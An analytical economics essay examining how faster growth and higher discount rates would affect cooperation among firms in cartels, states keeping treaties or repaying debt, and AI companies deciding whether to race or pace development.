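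A firm that can borrow and lend freely should value future profits at the market interest rate, however patient its owners are. Economists call this result Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher, who worked out the argument in 1930.

Suppose a firm can gain $10 million today by breaking an agreement, but would then lose $12 million of profit a year from now. Its owner can borrow at the market rate of 5%. The owner expects 30% growth and so, with θ = 1.5 and ρ = 1%, discounts goods at 46% a year, which makes the $12 million worth only $7.6 million to the owner today. Keeping the agreement is still better, because the owner can borrow $11.4 million now, repay the loan with the $12 million, and have $1.4 million more to spend today than from cheating. A patient owner would also keep the agreement, but would borrow less.

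Fisher separation replaces the owner's ρ + θg with the firm's cost of capital, but the owner's forecast of how fast the profits at stake will grow still matters. In the earlier example, two firms with a cost of capital of 10% and profits growing at 6% could tolerate a detection lag of up to 17 years. If their managers privately expect 9% growth while lenders still charge 10%, the limit rises to 69 years. So a manager who is more optimistic than the market should be more willing to cooperate, unless they also expect the boom to end the relationship.

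The argument holds only if lenders believe the $12 million will arrive. Lenders who doubt the boom will not lend against its profits, and members of an illegal cartel can hardly offer a bank their agreement as collateral. A large company can borrow against its other assets, so these limits matter most for young firms and those already deep in debt.

### The rates that firms use

Companies often tell investors their hurdle rate, the return they require from a new project. In 2014 the software company Intuit told analysts that its cost of capital was 9 to 9.5% and that it looked for investments yielding at least 15%. Keeping to an agreement resembles an investment, because a firm gives up money now for more later. With level profits and a δ* of 0.5, the longest lag two firms like Intuit could tolerate would be 5.0 years if they discounted future profits at 15%, compared with 7.8 years at 9.25%.

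In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected about 7,000 such statements from the conference calls of 3,000 firms in 20 countries. On average, firms require a return 3 percentage points above their cost of capital. The gap is larger for firms that face little competition, as members of most successful cartels do. The stated rates also seem to reflect real decisions, since firms that raise their discount rate invest less in the following year, by about as much as standard theory predicts. But these rates are for investment projects, and a sales director deciding whether to undercut a rival may not consider them.

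Hurdle rates also change slowly. Most firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year but change their discount rate less than once in five years. On average, the discount rate moves by a quarter of a point for each point that the cost of capital moves. Gormsen and Huber find almost no response within two years and a nearly complete one after more than five. They think firms adjust slowly on purpose, to keep their investment rules clear and stable. When the cost of capital fell between 2002 and 2020, American firms mostly left their discount rates where they were, and the average gap between the two grew from 3 points to 5. Firms thus became less patient relative to the market. They might respond just as little to a few years of a higher cost of capital, but a jump of 42 points, as when a boom is certain, would be hard for any firm to ignore.

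Firms' real discount rates can instead fall when expected inflation rises, because firms set hurdle rates in money terms and may leave them unchanged. If spending on data centres raised inflation for a few years, it could make some firms slightly more patient.

Managers can have their own reasons to discount future profits at a rate other than the firm's cost of capital. If a manager has a 20% chance of leaving each year and cares only about profits earned before then, the effective discount rate rises by 20 percentage points, as a 20% termination hazard would raise it. At a cost of capital of 10%, this shortens the tolerable lag from 6.9 years to 2.3. With θ = 1.5, consumption growth would have to rise by about 13 percentage points to have the same effect. Paying managers in shares that they must hold for years reduces the problem, provided the share price reflects how long the profits will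 last.

Fisher's argument does not apply to founders whose wealth is in company shares they cannot sell or borrow against, so their own expectations of growth matter again. But their consumption rises with the company's profits, so the stakes grow as fast as consumption. In a 30% boom, such a founder's effective discount rate would be 16% at θ = 1.5 and only 1% at θ = 1, assuming no termination hazard.

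Executives who fix prices also risk prison. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010) quotes Justice Department figures showing that American courts imposed more than 162 years of jail time in antitrust cases over three years. A year in prison is no less unpleasant for a richer person, so as growth makes executives richer, this penalty becomes larger relative to the profit. The risk of prison should discourage illegal cartels at any discount rate, but it doesn't affect lawful cooperation, such as a joint safety standard.

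### What happens when the discount rate keeps changing

Textbook models of collusion use a fixed discount factor, but Dal Bó lets it change at random. In the model, N identical firms compete on price. Each period, they all learn the current discount factor δ, which is drawn independently from a distribution between a and b with mean m, and then set their prices.

Let π be each firm's profit from colluding in the current period and π̄ its average over all periods. As in the standard cartel model, a firm that undercuts the others gains (N − 1)π at once and loses π̄ in every later period. It discounts the next period's loss by δ, and each loss after that by a further draw, worth m on average. The total is δπ̄(1 + m + m² + …), or δπ̄/(1 − m). No firm cheats as long as

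(N − 1)π ≤ δπ̄/(1 − m).

A firm also cannot earn more than its share of the monopoly profit, M. The best that the firms can do at each δ is therefore

π(δ) = min{ δπ̄/((N − 1)(1 − m)), M }.

If m is below 1 − 1/N, no collusion is possible. This threshold is the same as in the textbook model, but applies to the average discount factor instead of a fixed one. If m is at least 1 − a/(N − 1), the firms can charge the monopoly price in every period, even when they are most impatient. If m is between the two thresholds, they earn M when δ is high, and when δ is low their profit is proportional to δ.

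Collusive prices therefore rise with the current discount factor and with its average, and fall with its volatility. For example, suppose two firms take three years to detect cheating, so that each period lasts three years. In half the periods they discount at 4% a year, which gives a discount factor (δ) of 0.89, and in the other half at 46%, which gives 0.25. The average is 0.57. If the discount factor were constant at 0.57, the two firms could always charge the monopoly price.

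When δ varies, patient periods cannot make up for impatient ones, because firms already earn the full monopoly profit M in patient periods and extra patience cannot raise it. In impatient periods, firms could sustain only 58% of M even if a price war would cost them all of M. Average profit would then be 79% of M, so firms would have less to lose from a price war and could sustain less than 58% in impatient periods. This lowers the average again, until profit settles at 41% of M in impatient periods and 71% on average.

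Volatility matters only for firms that can barely sustain cooperation. In ordinary times, with m at 0.96, two firms would always hold the monopoly price as long as the discount factor never fell below 0.04. The threshold is 0.36 for ten firms and 0.76 for twenty. Yields moved by about 0.1 percentage points around major AI releases, which changes a yearly discount factor by roughly 0.001. Swings in AI optimism would have to be hundreds of times larger to stop these two firms from always holding the monopoly price.

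A boom that comes and goes also harms cooperation less than one that lasts. Suppose each year is equally likely to bring a discount factor of 0.96 or 0.63. Four firms with a one-year lag could charge the monopoly price every year, because even in an impatient year they expect to become patient again. If the factor stayed at 0.63, the same firms could not collude at all. Dal Bó assumes each year's factor is drawn independently and warns that the results may not hold otherwise. News about AI probably shifts expectations for years at a time, so the model fits a market whose expectations swing from year to year better than the start of a real boom.

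Prices are an awkward test of whether firms cooperate less when interest rates rise, because higher rates can push prices either way. In the collusion model, they push prices down. But when customers are slow to switch supplier, a low price today is an investment in tomorrow's sales, so patient firms charge less and higher rates push prices up. The working paper version by Dal Bó cites an economy-wide study by Rotemberg and Woodford that found low markups over cost when interest rates were high. This fits the collusion model, but the data are aggregate and firms can cut markups for many reasons. Most research has therefore looked at whether cartels survive.

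### Do cartels break up when interest rates rise?

Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, collected data on 524 cartels that the American authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They analysed how long 247 of them lasted, leaving out those that rigged bids. The average was 5.6 years and the longest was 27. They measured the interest rate as the yield on ten-year government bonds minus the previous year's inflation. When it was higher, cartels were significantly more likely to break up, as the theory predicts, but the formation of new cartels did not change with it.

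However, the authorities decide when many cartels end. Levenstein and Suslow say that breakups in their data largely follow trends in prosecution, and prosecutors broke up many cartels in the 1970s and 1980s. Real interest rates were unusually high for much of the 1980s, so part of the link between high rates and breakups could be coincidence. Levenstein and Suslow had no information on why each cartel ended.

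Levenstein and Suslow's earlier study covered 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990, and it separated those that the authorities ended from those that collapsed because of cheating, quarrels or new entrants. Market interest rates did not affect otherwise stable cartels, but the financial health of individual members did. The study identified the financially weakest member of each cartel in each year by comparing each firm's debts with its assets and its cash flow with its interest bill. Firms on the verge of bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding.

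This is what one would expect if Fisher separation holds for healthy firms and fails for those that cannot borrow. The American study did not find the same result, but most of its cartel members were private companies without published accounts, so it used figures for listed firms in the same industry. Those figures may be a poor guide to the cartel's weakest member. The study also suggests that market rates varied more over the fifty years of the American data, which would make an effect easier to see.

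The international study also suggests that cartels rely on threats less than the theory assumes. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that ended the year well ahead of its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to break up. Only 19% of cartels punished members, and those cartels were more likely to collapse. A firm that must hand back what it gains by overselling has little reason to cheat, whatever its discount rate.

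Lenhard (2021), in *Alles I.O.?*, argues that higher interest rates weaken a cartel by making future profits count for less, but also strengthen it by making cheating more expensive. A firm that undercuts its partners must pay for extra output before it can sell it, usually with borrowed money.

In Lenhard's model, two firms sell slightly different products and pay for production in advance, so at an interest rate of r, a unit with cost c costs them (1 + r)c. A rise in r lowers the firms' actual discount factor, 1/(1 + r). It also lowers the critical discount factor, the minimum needed to sustain the cartel, because a cheat's profit falls faster than a loyal member's. The cartel is more stable the further the actual factor lies above the critical one. As interest rates rise, stability follows a U-shape. It declines at first because the actual factor falls faster, then recovers because the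 critical factor falls faster.

Lenhard tested this on 615 firms in 114 cartels that the European Commission convicted between 1999 and 2016. Cartels were least stable at a real interest rate of about 3%. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the odds of a breakup in any quarter were nearly three times as high at 3% as at zero, and returned to their zero-rate level at 6%. Lenhard is right not to interpret the size of the coefficients, because the confidence intervals for the turning point run from below 1% to 10% and the data include only cartels that were caught.

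The model also fits the evidence less well than the shared U-shape suggests. In one example that Lenhard plots, where consumers value the product at ten times its unit cost, the formulas make collusion impossible only at interest rates between roughly 190% and 530% per period. Thinner profit margins and more similar products would lower the rate at which collusion is hardest to sustain, but a turning point at 3% requires much more specific conditions than the general argument implies. The fitted curve is also no guide to how cartels would behave in a boom, because a quadratic curve keeps falling and would make cartels practically unbreakable at a real rate of 15%.

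Still, the cost of financing a breach could matter a lot in AI, where a company that wants to take its rivals' customers first needs expensive computing capacity. Higher rates would then do more to protect an agreement on prices than a promise to hold back a risky model that a company has already built.

Sweden allowed cartels for much of the twentieth century. *Cartels as Shock Absorbers* (Forsbacka, Le Coq and Marvão, 2025) studies all the legal cartels there from 1947 to 1993, so its sample isn't limited to those that prosecutors found. When interest rates were higher, more cartels formed and fewer dissolved, the reverse of the American result. The paper treats interest rates as a borrowing cost and cartels as a way for firms to get through hard times together.

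| Study | Cartels | Effect of higher interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Levenstein and Suslow | 81 international | none, but members near bankruptcy ended cartels |
| Levenstein and Suslow | 247 American | more breakups, no effect on formation |
| Lenhard | 114 convicted in Europe | more breakups up to about 3%, fewer above |
| Forsbacka and colleagues | legal Swedish cartels | fewer breakups, more formation |

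These results disagree even on the direction of the effect, partly because the studies used different methods. According to Lenhard, earlier researchers who fitted a straight line to the same European data found that firms left cartels sooner when rates were low. The American study controlled for firms' debts, which would hide the financing effect and leave only the effect on patience. But if impatience strongly affected cooperation at ordinary interest rates, the effect would probably show up in more than one of the four samples.

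### What happens in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter sets the discount factor. Subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums, and after each round there is a fixed chance of another. If that chance is 75%, the discount factor is 0.75. Levenstein and Suslow report in a short review that experiments by Dal Bó in 2005 and by Bruttel in 2009 both found that discount rates matter for cooperation. They also mention an experiment in which a fall in demand did little harm to collusion when subjects could see the fall, but undermined collusion when they could not.

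Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled the data from many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Subjects cooperate more when the discount factor is above δ*, the minimum at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. But cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for a player who is quite unsure what the other will do.

One can put a number on that with the earlier calculation for players who are unsure of each other. If a player thinks that the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect from the start, cooperating is the better choice when

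δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

Game theorists call this the risk-dominance threshold. Unlike δ*, it depends on S, the payoff from being cheated. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, it is 2/3, whereas δ* is 1/2. Using it in place of δ* shortens every tolerable lag by about 40%. With θ = 1.5, ρ = 1%, fixed stakes and no termination hazard, the limits are:

| Growth | Cooperation is possible (δ* = 1/2) | Cooperation is a good bet (2/3) |
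|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.3 years | 10.1 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 30% | 1.5 years | 10.5 months |

For two rivals with a one-year lag, the discount factor of 0.63 in a 30% boom lies between the two thresholds. Cooperation would still be an equilibrium, but laboratory subjects often fail to reach it under these conditions. Even the second threshold may be too low, since Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded from a 2011 experiment that cooperation prevails only under conditions stricter than risk dominance.

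However, a random ending represents the risk that a relationship will end, while growth makes each later payoff worth less as the relationship continues. In theory the two are equivalent. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tested whether they are equivalent in practice by implementing the same discount factor in several ways. In some sessions the game could end after any round. In others, payoffs shrank at a known rate for a fixed number of rounds, followed either by a random ending or by a different, one-off game.

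Subjects cooperated most with the plain random ending. Future rounds seemed to give them a reason to cooperate only in the versions with a random ending somewhere. So the standard experiments may overstate how much cooperation would survive when payoffs shrink, as they do in a boom with fixed stakes. But subjects see the shrinking payoffs on a screen, whereas firms have to forecast them and have years to learn how their rivals behave.

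### How large a response should one expect?

Normal changes in interest rates probably have little effect on cooperation between firms. Suppose two firms discount level profits at 10% and have a δ* of 0.5. If their cost of capital rises by one point and they raise their discount rate by the full point, their tolerable lag falls from 6.9 years to 6.3. If they raise it by only a quarter of a point, in line with the average firm in Gormsen and Huber's data, the lag falls to 6.8 years. Few cartels would notice either change, which may be why the field studies disagree. The firms most likely to respond are those that cannot borrow, and a bad year affects them more than a change in market interest rates.

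No cartel study covers interest rates close to 46%, so laboratory experiments are a better guide to a full boom. Based on those experiments, a fall in the discount factor from 0.96 to 0.63 would make cooperation much rarer. A boom would cause a fall that large only if the stakes were fixed, breaches took about a year to detect, and owners and lenders both expected the boom. Rivals who can respond to a breach within a month would be largely unaffected.

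## Would faster growth make states less patient?

Firms compete for money, but states also want security and influence, which people do not value less as their incomes rise. The growth term θg applies only to payoffs that people consume, so whether faster growth makes a state less patient depends on what the state hopes to get from an agreement.

### What does a state want from cooperation?

A trade agreement provides goods, so states discount its future benefits by the same formula as firms, k = ρ + θg − γ + λ. Influence is different because the total is fixed. Suppose two states divide influence over a region 60 to 40. If both economies grow twentyfold, the shares still add up to 100, and the weaker state wants another point as much as it did before. States therefore discount future influence at about ρ + λ.

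In both cases, leaders who care only about their time in office add their yearly chance of leaving to the discount rate, just as managers who may leave their firm do. The table gives the longest tolerable lag in years for δ* = 0.5, θ = 1.5, ρ = 1% and no other termination hazard. The last two columns assume a leader with a 20% chance of leaving each year.

| What the agreement protects | g = 2% | g = 30% | Leader, g = 2% | Leader, g = 30% |
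|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of goods | 17.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Goods that grow with the economy | 35 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| A share of power | 69 | 69 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At ordinary growth rates, the leader's hold on office matters far more than the kind of payoff.

Rivals can soften this effect by punishing the leader instead of the country. *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments* (Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, 2000) models states that refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated but resume cooperation with the successor. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, so leaders who want to stay in office have a reason to keep agreements. The threat has little effect on a president in a final term, who may have left office long before anyone discovers the breach.

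The bottom row of the table also has a problem. If two states care only about their shares of a fixed total, one side's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to cooperate about. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, R equals P, so δ* is 1 and no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Real arms agreements offer something besides power, usually lower military spending or a smaller chance of war.

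If the benefit of an arms agreement is lower spending, a state that cheats gains power and loses savings, and growth reduces the value of the savings but not of the power. Suppose the yearly gain and the yearly loss are equally valuable at the start, and the savings are a fixed percentage of national income. If the gain and the loss have separate discount rates, the longest tolerable lag is 31 years at 2% growth and 3.6 years at 30%. So a boom could weaken an arms agreement even between governments that care a great deal about power. If the main benefit is a smaller chance of war, growth has little effect, because it does not devalue the loss from a breakdown either.

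The same kind of pact can be an economic matter between some states and a security matter between others. Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states worry about a partner gaining more than they do if the partner could use that gain against them militarily, and worry less if war is too costly to be a realistic option. By that reasoning, growth would affect a tariff deal between Canada and Norway more than one between the United States and China.

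### The discount rates that governments publish

In its February 2026 guidance, the British Treasury discounted most benefits at 3.5% a year but health benefits at 1.5%. The health rate leaves out the 2% wealth effect because extra years of life do not become less valuable as incomes rise. The same reasoning would apply to relative power, although the guidance does not discuss it.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which led to the recent cut in the British rate, recommended abolishing the separate health rate. Officials would instead let the money value of health rise by about 2% a year and discount it like everything else. Freeman and Groom say this would make no material difference to the result. In the notation used here, the current method uses a k without θg, while the proposed one uses a k that includes θg and subtracts a γ equal to θg.

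The review also updated the Ramsey calculation itself:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

The terms are ρ, θ times expected growth, and an allowance for rare economic disasters. Freeman and Groom compared the result with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines, and settled on 2%. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which gives the new headline rate of 3%. Projects that protect people in a war, a pandemic or a large terrorist attack bring their benefits when people are worst off, so the review recommended 1.5% for them. Two states with a δ* of 0.5 could tolerate a lag of 23 years at 3% and 47 years at 1.5%.

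With 30% growth, the same calculation would give 38.5%. But official discount rates change slowly. The British government has promised a review every five years, according to the University of York. Freeman and Groom want an earlier review if growth forecasts change materially. They also advise against using a standard discount rate for the largest projects, some of which could change the economy's growth rate.

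The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets American discount rates in Circular A-94, which does not use the Ramsey rule. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked a 2023 version and restored the one from 1992. For public investments and regulations, OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) prescribes a real rate of 7%, roughly what an average private investment earned before tax at the time. When officials only compare the costs of different ways to reach the same goal, they use the government's borrowing rate. For 2026, OMB (2026) puts that rate at 1.1% after inflation for three-year projects and 2.0% for projects of twenty years or more.

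According to the circular, comparisons of defence systems often belong in this second group. The same government might therefore discount the benefits of a motorway at 7% and the costs of a missile at 2%. Expectations of a boom would change the 2% rate through the bond market within a year, but the 7% rate would change only if OMB rewrote the circular.

These rates are weak evidence of whether a state would keep a treaty. American officials use the low rate to find the cheapest way to provide something the government has already decided to provide, not to weigh future security against present gains. Governments also choose their rates partly for domestic reasons. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the British Treasury wanted its cut to give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing". And leaders deciding whether to build a banned weapon are unlikely to base the decision on a calculation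 of net present value.

### What sovereign debt shows about patience

Government borrowing is better evidence of how states behave. Creditors can rarely seize a foreign government's property, so the government repays mainly because default would bring trouble later, such as losing access to loans.

*Defaultable Debt, Interest Rates and the Current Account* (Aguiar and Gopinath, 2006) models a government that decides every quarter whether to repay its foreign debt. If it defaults, it cannot borrow for a while, and the country loses 2% of its output during that time. The government almost never defaults when changes in income are only temporary. Defaults are roughly ten times as common, though still rare, when the trend of income shifts. A lasting setback makes future access to loans less valuable to the government, so it loses less by defaulting.

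The cost of a default rises and falls with the size of the economy, so this is the effect of growing stakes again. But a country that expects to be much richer also wants to borrow more now and has more reason to put off paying. Aguiar and Gopinath use θ = 2, so each percentage point of lasting growth adds one point to k, as in the earlier formula with γ = g.

Aguiar and Gopinath set their simulated government's discount factor at 0.8 per quarter, equivalent to a ρ of 89% a year, to get it to borrow and default as much as it does. Cristina Arellano's *Default Risk and Income Fluctuations in Emerging Economies* (2008) assumes different default costs and needs a ρ of only about 19%, which is close to what a leader with a 20% yearly chance of losing office would use. Economists choose these numbers to make a model fit, so they are weak evidence of anyone's actual patience. Still, both are far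 above the 1% I used for ρ in the examples, and even a 30% boom would be a modest addition to 89%.

Interest rates matter in a second way. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) that the threat of losing future loans is not enough to make a country repay. The country could default when its debt is high, put the money it owed into foreign savings, and draw on those savings in bad years instead of borrowing.

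Christian Hellwig and Guido Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, found that the threat can work after all if the interest rate is no higher than the growth rate. The country can then pay off old loans with new ones forever without its debt outgrowing its income. It never has to pay lenders more than they lend it, so it has nothing to gain from default.

Under the Ramsey rule with certain growth, the interest rate minus the growth rate equals k for stakes that grow with the economy, leaving out λ. With θ = 1.5, a boom would widen this gap from 2 percentage points to 16 and make this kind of promise harder to keep. In practice, demand for safe assets often holds government borrowing rates below growth. OMB's thirty-year rate of 2.0% is below the 2.5% US growth that the median forecaster expects in the survey by Karger and colleagues. A boom that raised interest rates more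 than growth would remove that margin.

Growth seems to be only one influence on whether governments repay their debts. In *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (2007), Michael Tomz and Mark Wright found that only about 60% of the defaults they studied from 1820 to 2004 began when output was below its trend. Many governments also kept paying through slumps.

### Does growth change the incentive to fight?

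Growth raises both the losses from war and the value of winning. *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) models two groups that can either share a country's resources or fight for all of them. Fighting destroys part of the current year's output, while the winner keeps the resources permanently. If output doubles permanently, the losses and the prize both double, so the incentive to fight stays the same. A bad year reduces what fighting destroys but not the long-term prize, so it makes fighting more attractive.

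As a simplified example, suppose the two groups share output equally, an attacker has a 51% chance of winning, and fighting destroys 80% of that year's output. Suppose also that the yearly discount factor is 0.96 and utility equals output. In units of a normal year's output, peace is then worth 12.5 to each group and attacking is worth 12.3. If output halves for one year, peace is worth 12.25 and attacking 12.29, so the groups fight. If output halves permanently, peace is worth 6.25 and attacking 6.17, so they don't fight.

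In this model, patience makes war more attractive because an attack brings losses now and gains later. At a discount factor of 0.98, the groups would fight even in a normal year. Fixed stakes and 30% growth imply a factor of 0.63, at which they would keep the peace even in the bad year.

The timing of a boom can also matter. If both groups learn that output will double next year, they lose little by fighting now compared with what they could win, as in a bad year, and in the example they fight. This holds if extra output keeps its full value. At θ = 1 the effect disappears, and above 1 the prospect of being richer makes fighting less attractive.

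The best-known evidence comes from civil wars. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti, 2004) used changes in rainfall to estimate how growth affected conflict in 41 African countries. It found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone (2011) argued in a comment on the paper that the result reflected unusually wet earlier years, not droughts. Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about how states would respond to a lasting boom, because these are poor farming economies and rainfall shocks are temporary.

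A boom that one rival enjoys and the other misses could be more dangerous than one they share, because a state that is gaining power cannot bind itself to a promise not to exploit its future advantage (Powell, *War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006). Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight before its odds worsen. Suppose the declining state could win half of a contested prize by fighting now, but expects its share to fall permanently to 30% from next year if it doesn't. Even if the rising state gave it the whole prize this year, a declining state that discounts power at 1% a year would rather fight, unless war would destroy more than about 39% of the prize. This result depends on the shift in the states' shares and does not involve their average growth.

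### Patience also makes bargaining slower

In the examples so far, the rivals have known what agreement they want. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must first settle on one of many possible agreements. Patience helps states keep an agreement, but it can also delay their reaching one. If they expect its terms to affect them for a long time, each has a reason to hold out for a better deal.

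Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Take two possible deals. Each gives one side 3 units a year and the other side 2, and until they agree both get nothing. A state that gives in now receives 2/k in total. If it waits a little longer, it loses 2 units per year of delay, but the other side may give in first, which would be worth an extra 1/k. Let h be the yearly rate at which the other side gives in. The state is indifferent between conceding and waiting when

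h/k = 2, so h = 2k.

Both sides concede at this rate, so the expected delay is 1/(2h), or 1/(4k). That is about 6 years when k is 4% and about 6 months when k is 46%. For two states that discount only at ρ, as in a contest over power, the delay is 25 years when ρ is 1%.

So 30% growth with fixed stakes cuts both the expected delay and the longest tolerable lag by a factor of 11.5. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly the states can detect a breach. With a lag of one year and a δ* of 0.5, the agreement is enforceable at both growth rates, and the states reach it about five and a half years sooner at 30% growth. With a lag of five years, the agreement is enforceable only at 2% growth, so at 30% the states would have nothing worth bargaining over.

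The delay loses the states a fifth of the agreement's value at any k, because less patient states reach agreement sooner but discount each year of waiting more. A shorter delay helps most when each year without an agreement brings a separate danger, such as an accident during an arms race. The model is very simple, because the states cannot compromise and each knows exactly what the other stands to gain.

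### Treaty breaches that took years to come out

Detection has been slow in some of the best-documented cases. When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

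The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* in January 2014 that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile as early as 2008. The American government formally accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations of its own.

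The table shows the highest growth rate at which each lag would have been tolerable, again with δ* = 0.5, θ = 1.5 and ρ = 1%.

| Lag | Years | Fixed stakes | Stakes that grow with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, to American suspicions | 5 | 8.6% | 26% |
| Biological weapons, to the defection | 14 | 2.6% | 8% |
| Biological weapons, to the Russian admission | 17 | 2.1% | 6% |
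| INF, to the American accusation | 6 | 7.0% | 21% |
| INF, to the American withdrawal | 11 | 3.5% | 11% |

Whether or not the stakes grow, all of these lags are tolerable at 2% growth and none are at 30%. If both the gain and the loss were a matter of power or survival, all the lags would be tolerable at either growth rate.

Yet both breaches happened at ordinary growth rates, so a δ* of 0.5 was probably too low. At a k of 4% and a lag of five years, cheating is worthwhile if the yearly gain is more than 4.5 times the yearly loss after detection. This may well have been true for the Soviet Union, whose leadership lost little by being caught because the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and did not rebuild them when it became suspicious. In a 30% boom with fixed stakes, cheating would be worthwhile even if the yearly gain were only a ninth of the yearly loss.

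Russia's position was similar in that the missile offered it gains that did not depend on the United States, since its officials had complained for years that the INF Treaty did not bind China and other neighbours. The American response was also slow. The United States did not test a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range until 16 days after it withdrew from the treaty.

States can shorten these lags if they agree to inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, years before the disputed tests. Cutting the lag from six years to one would protect an agreement even if growth rose from 2% to 30%, at least when δ* is 0.5.

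The United States and China do not yet have an agreement on AI that either could breach. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. In Fearon's terms they are still bargaining, and if they see AI mainly as a contest for power, faster growth would not hurry them toward a deal.

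## What do models of the AI race say about patience?

The leading AI companies have no agreement to slow down, although several of their leaders have said they would like one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such firms find it hard to coordinate.

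In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement urging the American government to back an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

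Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms that care only about profit would limit their own pace without a government making them. Patience matters less in their results than the folk theorem would suggest.

### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause up to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, advances at a fixed fraction v of that maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm's capability exceeds the threshold. It then occurs at a yearly rate h and permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

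A firm's yearly profit is

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B its rival's, both measured in years of full-speed development. A firm that develops at full speed therefore adds α a year to the growth of its own profits and takes β a year from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance. Their profits grow at α − β if they race at full speed, and at v(α − β) if they pace themselves, which here means keeping level with the safety threshold.

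Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and v is one half. Profits then grow by 10% a year in a race and by 5% with pacing. If the firms discount profits at r and the hazard h is constant, racing for ever from the threshold is worth

1/(r − α + β + h)

times current profits, and pacing for ever is worth

1/(r − v(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more than racing if h exceeds (1 − v)(α − β), the growth both firms give up by slowing down together. This is 5% in the example, so if h is below 5%, either firm would do better to race, whatever the other did.

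A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival races on and takes customers either way, so the firm loses its own extra growth, (1 − v)α, and gets nothing back. In the example this is 10%. Racing against a rival that always races therefore remains the best choice until the hazard reaches 10%. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Disaster hazard | In the example | Which behaviour is an equilibrium |
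|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | below 5% | only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5–10% | racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | above 10% | only pacing |

For these results, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms react only to the current state of the race and not to who broke a promise. When firms pace in the middle region, a firm that is slightly ahead holds back while the other catches up at full speed, and then both keep level with the threshold. Each firm slows down because it expects the other to do so. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example from this region, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

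Faster safety research (a higher v) favours pacing in this model. Firms give up less growth by waiting, which lowers both cutoffs. But if the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed.

### Where the discount rate enters

Neither cutoff depends on the discount rate r. A cartel member who cheats gains first and is punished later, so its choice depends on its patience. In the race, profits grow faster every year and the danger is the same every year, so both the gain and the danger are yearly percentages of the same stream of future profits. A patient firm cares more about surviving to receive that stream, but it also cares more about how much racing would increase it.

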